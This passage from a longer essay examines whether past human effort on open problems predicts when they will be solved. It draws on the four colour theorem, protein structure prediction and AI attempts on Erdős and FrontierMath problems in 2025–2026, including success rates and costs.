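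Based on effort alone, the 2,600 researcher-years from 2007 to 2020 had a 46% chance of success under the gamma model and 11% under the log-uniform model. A forecaster using the method would also have noted that physics looked unpromising for large proteins, and that the database approach would improve as the collection grew. Dill and colleagues mention a conjecture that understanding how proteins fold might lead to fast prediction. The forecaster could easily have taken this to be the only way and been too pessimistic, by multiplying the chances of solving two open problems. Prediction succeeded without an explanation of folding.

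Comparing sequences provided a new source of information. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Positions that change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close together in space. Finding these positions requires large collections of sequences, which cheap DNA sequencing supplied, and neural networks turned out to be very good at detecting the linked changes.

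DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain to fit them. It produced accurate structures for 24 of 43 protein segments without a usable known relative, compared with 14 for the next best method. The best entries in this category typically scored around 40 in 2016 and nearly 60 in 2018.

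Judging by effort alone at the end of 2018, the 400 researcher-years of the next two years had a 7% chance of success under the gamma model and a 1.4% chance under the log-uniform model. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that neural networks had transformed the problem would have raised the gamma estimate to 34%. Simply extrapolating the scores would have given a better forecast still, since another rise of 20 points would bring the score on the hardest proteins to nearly 80 by 2020.

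It reached 87. The second AlphaFold computed the positions of the atoms directly, after training on the Protein Data Bank for a few weeks with the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median best score over all single proteins passed 90 that year. AlphaFold's lead was large even though other groups had also improved greatly. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* puts AlphaFold's result at two to three times that of the next groups, on a measure of how far each group stood above the average.

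### What remains unsolved

Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, found almost no improvement in predictions for single proteins in 2024, probably because the predictions already match experiments to within experimental error. Most of the weaker results were for proteins with more than 500 amino acids.

Other kinds of structure are much harder to predict:

- **Protein complexes.** *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the prediction of several proteins bound together an unsolved challenge. Even the leading groups reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of the targets. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially difficult.
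- **RNA.** Almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and neural networks did no better than older methods.
- **Proteins with several shapes.** Of ten targets that switch between distinct shapes, only one yielded fairly accurate structures for states that nobody had seen before.
- **Drug binding.** Methods often placed a small molecule correctly on a protein but were bad at predicting how tightly it binds. Giving participants the measured structure did not help, so better structure prediction alone is unlikely to fix this.

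Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is the most likely reason for the trouble with RNA, though they allow that RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and such structures remain slow and expensive to obtain. By contrast, the OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules in five years. If data is the obstacle, predictions for these complexes should improve well before those for RNA.

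Recent results with general-purpose AI fit the same explanation. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that the best coding agents predict protein structures reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately when they cannot. In a Xinhua article, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a team from Tianjin came first in several categories of the seventeenth CASP, held in 2026, including complexes. They give rankings instead of accuracy scores, so their article does not show whether the problems in those categories have been solved.

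No one has fully explained how a protein folds, either. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* accepts that structure prediction may be solved but says the folding process remains unsolved. Recording "protein folding" as solved in 2020 is a milder version of the mistake made in 1879.

### Effort, tools and warning signs

The table shows each model's probability of a solution within the amount of effort that actually followed. An observer at the time could not have known that amount, so the probabilities are useful only for judging the models in hindsight.

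| Problem and date | Estimated effort so far (researcher-years) | Further effort before the solution | Gamma, a = 1, b = 10 | Log-uniform, M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, 1890 | 5 | 165 | 92% | 29% |
| Four colours, 1950 | 100 | 70 | 39% | 6% |
| Four colours, 1970 | 150 | 20 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Protein structure, 2007 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 46% | 11% |
| Protein structure, 2016 | 4,800 | 800 | 14% | 3% |
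| Protein structure, end of 2018 | 5,200 | 400 | 7% | 1.4% |

The low figures just before each solution aren't errors in themselves, because a model that spreads its probability over a wide range must assign a small chance to any short stretch of work, including the one that succeeds. Still, ranking the two problems by past effort would have been badly wrong about the timing. The four colour problem had a record like A's in 1890 and took another 86 years to solve, while protein structure prediction had a record like B's in 2018 and was solved two years later.

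Past effort was a better guide to which approaches would keep failing. By 1950, mathematicians could reasonably doubt that Kempe's plan would ever give a proof short enough to do by hand, and nobody has found one since. By 2007, researchers could reasonably doubt that simulating physics would soon predict the shapes of large proteins, and a different approach predicted them first.

New tools explain the timing much better. Computers became faster and protein databases grew over decades, and people outside the leading groups could follow both trends, so neither solution depended on a single invention that nobody could foresee. This is why discounting effort that predates a tool brings the estimates for 1970 and 2018 closer to what happened.

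There were other signs of progress. Heesch had estimated how many configurations the four colour proof needed and how long a computer would take to check them, so people could identify what was missing and track how much remained. A 20-point jump in CASP scores was informative because the scores had a known endpoint, unlike the minimum size of a counterexample to the four colour theorem.

The same signs can precede a failure. Before he took up map colouring, Haken attacked the Poincaré conjecture in a similar way. He reduced it to 200 cases and solved 198, but could not do the last two. By that count, the problem was 99% finished. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a completely different method. Fusion also had a costed plan in 1976, but it still has no demonstration reactor.

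### Hindsight bias

This section covers these two problems because they were solved. That makes the early signs of a solution look more reliable than they are, since people rarely write detailed histories of problems that showed the same signs but stayed open. Two successes cannot show how often a plan with an estimate of the work required, or a sudden jump in scores, leads to a solution.

The histories are selective. Appel and Haken mention that attempts on the four colour problem drew on many areas of mathematics, but they describe only the work that led directly to the proof. A reader who counts approaches from that account will count too few, and most of them will look promising. Heesch's plan stands out among the ideas of 1950 partly because we know it worked. At the time it was one of many, and it came from a man who had spent years as a schoolteacher and struggled to get money for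 computing.

Hindsight also affects the numbers, because the 30% chance that computers or neural networks had transformed the problem is a guess by someone who knows that they did. An observer in 1970 who agreed with Tutte might have guessed 5%, which would have lowered the estimate for the next six years from 28% to 14%.

A list of open problems written before they were solved can still give a biased picture of how often such problems get solved, if later writers chose the list for its results. In the late 1940s Karl Weise, a professor at Kiel, described three long-standing unsolved problems to his students: how to tell whether a tangled loop of string is really knotted, the Poincaré conjecture, and the four colour problem. Mathematicians have since solved all three, but Wilson tells the story because Haken was one of the students and went on to work on each of them.

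A fairer test would start from a list such as the 125 big unsolved questions that Science published in 2005, which included protein folding. Someone would estimate the effort, approaches and missing tools for each question using only what people knew in 2005, preferably without knowing which have been solved since. They could then forecast which questions were tractable and compare the forecasts with the results for all 125, including the questions that are still open.

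## Checking the inference against AI attempts on lists of open problems

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems attempted hundreds of open problems at a time, which allows a test that the ordinary history of mathematics does not. Mathematicians tend to avoid problems that look hopeless, so the effort a problem receives partly depends on how hard it seems. An AI system working through a whole list can put about the same effort into every problem, regardless of how much people have already worked on it. If long human failure is a sign of difficulty, the system should solve neglected problems much more often than heavily worked ones. For problems like A and B, the predicted ratio of success rates is 78 under the gamma model (a = 1, b = 10) and 105 under the log-uniform model (M = 1,000,000).

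Failed attempts to solve a problem may still leave partial results in the literature, which AI systems have read. Heavy human effort can therefore help an AI system even though it also suggests that the problem is hard.

### The first runs on the Erdős problems

Bloom's website suits the test because it mixes famous questions with forgotten ones. According to Quanta Magazine, he started collecting Erdős's problems in 2023 because he struggled to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten.

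*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried an AI agent in December 2025 on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its own checking step passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of those and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős meant.

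Nine of the 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. The agent pointed to the published solution in five cases and rediscovered a known solution in the other four. That left four new results, two of which solved only part of a problem. The agent therefore produced something new for about 0.6% of the list.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems were still listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of them, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues think that the right expert could easily have solved all of them, with one possible exception, and that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself.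 They had once counted nine new results, but further literature searches cut the number to four.

The finding about obscurity covers only the problems that the agent solved. Feng and colleagues did not rate how much attention the other 687 had received, and many of those are probably obscure too. If 80% of the whole list were obscure, four problems picked at random would all be obscure 41% of the time, and 13 would all be obscure about 5% of the time. The finding is therefore suggestive, but its strength depends on the percentage of the list that is obscure, which nobody has measured. Obscurity also didn't make a problem easy for the agent. If 80% of the list, or 560 problems, were obscure, the agent settled only about 2% of them.

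Other AI systems had produced new solutions to six more Erdős problems by early 2026. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for four of these, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three of the arguments seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. In these cases, past human effort had made the problems easier for AI, although nobody had solved them.

A later DeepMind agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It resolved 9 (2.5%) of the 353 statements about Erdős problems that contributors to an open-source library had translated into Lean by then, but it solved fewer problems than that suggests. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent clearly solved four. Whether it solved a fifth depends on what "density" means, and the other two remain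 open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant.

### Sixty-eight harder problems

Nobody had sorted either of those lists by importance or past effort. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Most had received much attention in recent decades. Bloom relied on his own judgement instead of measuring effort, but few of the 68 can have a record like A's.

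Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Each model had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The other four, two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, which was over the limit and did not count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at an older model's prices, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost about $550 each.

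Astra's 3% is higher than the 0.6% from December 2025, even though Bloom had picked harder problems. The solver had changed, so the increase doesn't show that heavily worked problems are easier. The other four models tried the same 68 conjectures and solved none.

Requiring a Lean proof may also make it harder to solve problems whose solutions rely on advanced theory, since the model has to rebuild any theory that Lean's library lacks. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, discussed below, took 18 pages in prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A budget of $300 would probably not have been enough to produce a solution like that.

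### What repeated attempts show

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
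| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra therefore succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five conjectures and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. Part of the contrast is automatic, because the five are the conjectures it solved at least once, but chance cannot explain all of it. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, the 14 successes would typically have fallen on about 13 different conjectures, and the chance of six successes in six attempts on a given conjecture would have been about 1 in 7 million.

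A fairer comparison separates the original benchmark run from the later attempts. Astra solved three conjectures in the original run, counting one that went over budget, and succeeded in 9 of 11 later attempts on those three. It succeeded in only 2 of about 120 later attempts on the conjectures it had failed to solve, despite the larger budgets. A single failure by Astra was therefore strong evidence that it would fail again on the same conjecture, as one would expect if the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty.

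After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The conjectures that Astra reliably solved seem to have been ones that could be settled in several ways.

Past human effort would have been a poor guide to which of the 68 problems would be solved first. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as the first n powers of 2, starting from 1. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets mathematicians had found, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as you like.

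By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. Epoch AI attributes many of these solutions to one OpenAI release that month.

### How quickly the other Erdős problems fell

That 25% can be compared with a rough rate for ordinary Erdős problems in the months before August. In early 2026 Bloom's site had 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved and 696 were not. By August it had 1,217, of which 565 were solved. That is 82 more solved problems, but Bloom had also added 38 problems, some of which may already have had solutions when he added them. So between 44 and 82 of the 696 were solved in about seven months, or 6% to 12%.

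Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre as the 68. Adding those to the 68 that were still open gives a difficult group of which AI had solved 4% to 7%. AI seems to have solved problems in general at most about three times as often as difficult ones, a much smaller gap than the models predict for A and B.

These rates are not directly comparable, though. The 6% to 12% includes problems that people solved without AI and problems that turned out to have a published solution, while Bloom's estimate covers only AI. He also had to judge the calibre of problems after seeing them solved, when they may have looked easier.

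The 25% figure is even harder to compare with anything. It covers about two months, including OpenAI's release, and Epoch AI's list of solutions does not track the site's other 587 open problems. The 68 also attracted extra attempts once they were on a list of important problems, starting with Epoch AI's own, on which it spent $220,000. If a smaller share of the other 587 were solved in those two months, that could be because fewer people had tried AI systems on them.

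### Problems with effort ratings

Epoch AI's other list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, comes closer to recording past effort. It began with 14 problems whose answers a computer program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also estimated how long the most capable mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors generally warned that these time estimates were quite possibly no better than noise, but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range contains a little information.

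Mathematicians made these ratings before anyone had solved the problems, so comparing the solved problems with the unsolved ones would be a good test. But Epoch AI's current problem pages leave the ratings out, including *Sensitivity versus Degree for Boolean Multilinear Polynomials*, which covers an unsolved problem closely related to the sensitivity conjecture. Older copies of two other pages do give ratings, but both of those problems have since been solved, so they cannot show whether AI does worse on problems with more failed attempts.

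Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gave a guess of 1–3 months for an expert to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* gave a guess of 3–12 months for finding a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. Both problems had received 5–10 serious attempts. AI solved the hypergraph problem first, as the guesses would suggest, but two cases are very weak evidence.

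The guess for M23 looks optimistic given the past failed attempts on the problem. If the ideal expert had an even chance of solving it in seven and a half months, and seven people as good as that expert had each tried for six months, the problem would have had only about a 2% chance of staying open. Either the attempts were shorter than six months or the people making them were less suited to the problem. A count of serious attempts is hard to use without knowing which.

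Will Brian and Paul Larson posed the hypergraph problem in a 2019 paper. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro found a solution during the pilot phase. Epoch AI then tested six other models four times each on the problem. Three recent models together solved it in 5 of 12 attempts, and three earlier models failed in all 12. The history of human attempts was the same for every model, so it can't explain the difference. Brian had previously wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible, but it had seemed hard to work out.

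M23 had a longer history. Between 1984 and 1989 mathematicians found suitable polynomials for all but M23 of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which are exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. Jackson (2026) says in *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* that M23 resisted every attempt for nearly four decades. In August 2026 a team including Jackson and Xiaoyu Huang solved it with help from AI. Huang, Jackson and colleagues explain in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* that they used a numerical algorithm and a "non-rigid" choice of elements from the group, whereas the successes of the 1980s came from the rigidity method and refinements of it. The old failures may therefore have been weaker evidence about this approach than their number suggests.

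Whether M23 counts as a success for AI depends on how joint work by humans and AI is classified. Epoch AI first recorded it as solved by humans, because one of the researchers had said it was practically impossible to clearly separate human reasoning from AI reasoning. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but had not worked alone.

An old problem on the list could still have received little work. In July 2026 David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, found an explicit description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object in number theory. The problem dated from 1982. David Roe, who proposed it for the list, had suggested that the main difficulty was that the answer would probably be messy, which might put people off without making the problem very hard.

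The list has changed, which complicates any count of successes. It grew to 50 problems in July 2026, but Epoch AI has removed two problems that AI had solved, including the hypergraph problem, saying that neither was notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines its lowest tier partly by past effort, requiring that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. The hypergraph problem was only seven years old. The removals may be reasonable, but counting successes only among the current 50 misses these two, both on less important problems.

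### Heavily studied problems that fell

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved this, which is known as the unit distance conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof came up while the company was evaluating a model it had not yet released. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this conjecture and two other Erdős problems that AI solved as famous, each with numerous papers and partial results behind it, so obscurity cannot explain why they had stayed open.

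In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map passes a simple test of being reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere.

Like problems 1 and 74 on Bloom's list, both of these conjectures turned out to be false. Nobody can prove a false conjecture, so years spent on attempted proofs are only weak evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years had gone into a false conjecture, 900 on trying to prove it and 100 on looking for a counterexample. The gamma model gives the next 50 years of searching for a counterexample a 5% chance of success if all 1,000 years count, but a 31% chance if only the 100 do. It therefore helps to ask specialists which answer they expected and how many of them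 had seriously tried to prove the opposite.

At the beginning of August OpenAI released results on ten more long-standing problems, in fields ranging from coding theory to group theory. In October it released far more, having obtained 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9%. Its rate on the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list may have been higher. Seventeen of them had been solved by the end of the month, many in OpenAI's release, and seven would be enough for a rate of 10%. If so, OpenAI solved heavily studied problems at least as often as problems from a much broader list. But the comparison depends on how OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems and how much computing it used on each.

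The Riemann hypothesis had almost certainly received more human work than any of these. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on the vertical line at 1/2. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A list of problems from a 2026 workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics included less ambitious goals, such as proving that no zeros lie to the right of 0.99999. Mathematicians already knew that none lay at 1 or beyond, so even that would have been progress. The same list suggested that AI might help with M23. AI proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

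Someone who treated the Riemann hypothesis as a problem like B would have estimated a 0.2% to 1% chance that the next 50 researcher-years of work would solve it. One success is compatible with that estimate, because AI systems attempted many famous problems and people mostly hear about the ones they solved. Testing such estimates requires a list of problems with a known number of failures.

### Unreported failures and unequal attempts

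Most announcements of AI results in mathematics leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained about this and about how often the cost of attempts goes undisclosed. For example, thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve its ten August problems would cost roughly $2,000. That figure covers the ten solutions, and it is not clear how much OpenAI spent on problems it failed to solve.

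In Epoch AI's work with Astra, the 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Anyone who saw only the successes would have underestimated the total cost by a factor of about 48.

Epoch AI hoped that FrontierMath: Open Problems would supply something of a "denominator" for AI results, but its website stopped displaying failed AI attempts on individual problems in June 2026. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems is also useful as a denominator, though a single overall rate does not show whether AI solved neglected problems more often than famous ones.

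Unreported failures make AI look more capable on every kind of problem. They distort the comparison between neglected and heavily studied problems only if reporting differs between the two. It probably does, because solutions to famous problems make news, while solutions to obscure ones may not be worth writing up. Famous problems are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the announced successes.

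Unequal effort by the AI systems can have the same effect. Suppose a company makes one attempt at each of 600 obscure problems, with a 5% chance of success. It also makes ten attempts at each of 60 famous problems, with a 2% chance each time. It would solve about 5% of the obscure problems and 18% of the famous ones, even though a single attempt at a famous problem is less than half as likely to succeed.

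Something like this may have happened with Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and -1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported that three people and Claude had found one with 668 rows, which solved another problem on Epoch AI's list. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita guesses that this took some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a well-designed system for running it, and a lot of computing. He points out that most mathematicians lack Anthropic's resources. Epoch AI's own tests give a model four tries at each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per try, so a failure there does not come from the same solver as the success at Anthropic.

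### Two explanations

One explanation for these results is that human effort predicts AI success poorly because different problems are hard for people and for AI. Another is that human failure was good evidence about human methods, but much of that record is irrelevant to AI because it is a new tool.

The number of solutions on Bloom's list is hard to explain without one or the other. Suppose each of the 68 conjectures had already received 500 researcher-years of work. Solving a quarter of them would then take about 170 more researcher-years on each under the gamma model, and about 2,800 under the log-uniform model. Nobody did that much conventional work in two months, and Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours. If AI had instead made the old record irrelevant, solving a quarter of them would take the equivalent of only about three researcher-years per conjecture under the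 gamma model.

DeepMind's early results don't rule out the idea that human effort never mattered. Its agent solved only problems that experts considered minor, but difficult problems like Bloom's made up only about a tenth of the list. If the agent had been equally likely to solve any problem, all four of its new results would still have come from the other nine-tenths about 66% of the time.

Changes over time are better evidence for the second explanation. Three earlier models failed in all 12 attempts at the hypergraph problem, and three newer ones then solved it, though human mathematicians had contributed nothing new in between. Only the newest of the five models in Epoch AI's benchmark run solved any of Bloom's conjectures. We would expect both results if each generation of models amounts to a new tool.

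AI could be a new tool in this sense without inventing new theories. As of July 2026, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques. If so, people had failed on those problems partly because they hadn't found the right combination of known techniques, as with the sensitivity conjecture. Such failures would be much less informative about whether a problem is tractable for a system that can try far more combinations than a person. A problem that needs a new theory could still be as hard as its record suggests.

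Earlier researcher-years could still carry some weight. If the AI work on each of the 68 conjectures was equivalent to ten researcher-years, then under the gamma model a 25% success rate implies that the 500 earlier years should count as about 20. Each year of human failure would then count for a twenty-fifth of a year of failure with AI. This figure depends on guesses, and it would not apply to a problem that AI systems had already worked on for a long time.

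Evidence from AI failures can go out of date just as quickly. Astra left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved, and its repeated failures were a reliable sign that it would fail on them again. Yet 12 of the 63 had been solved by 29 October, less than three months after Bloom drew up the list.
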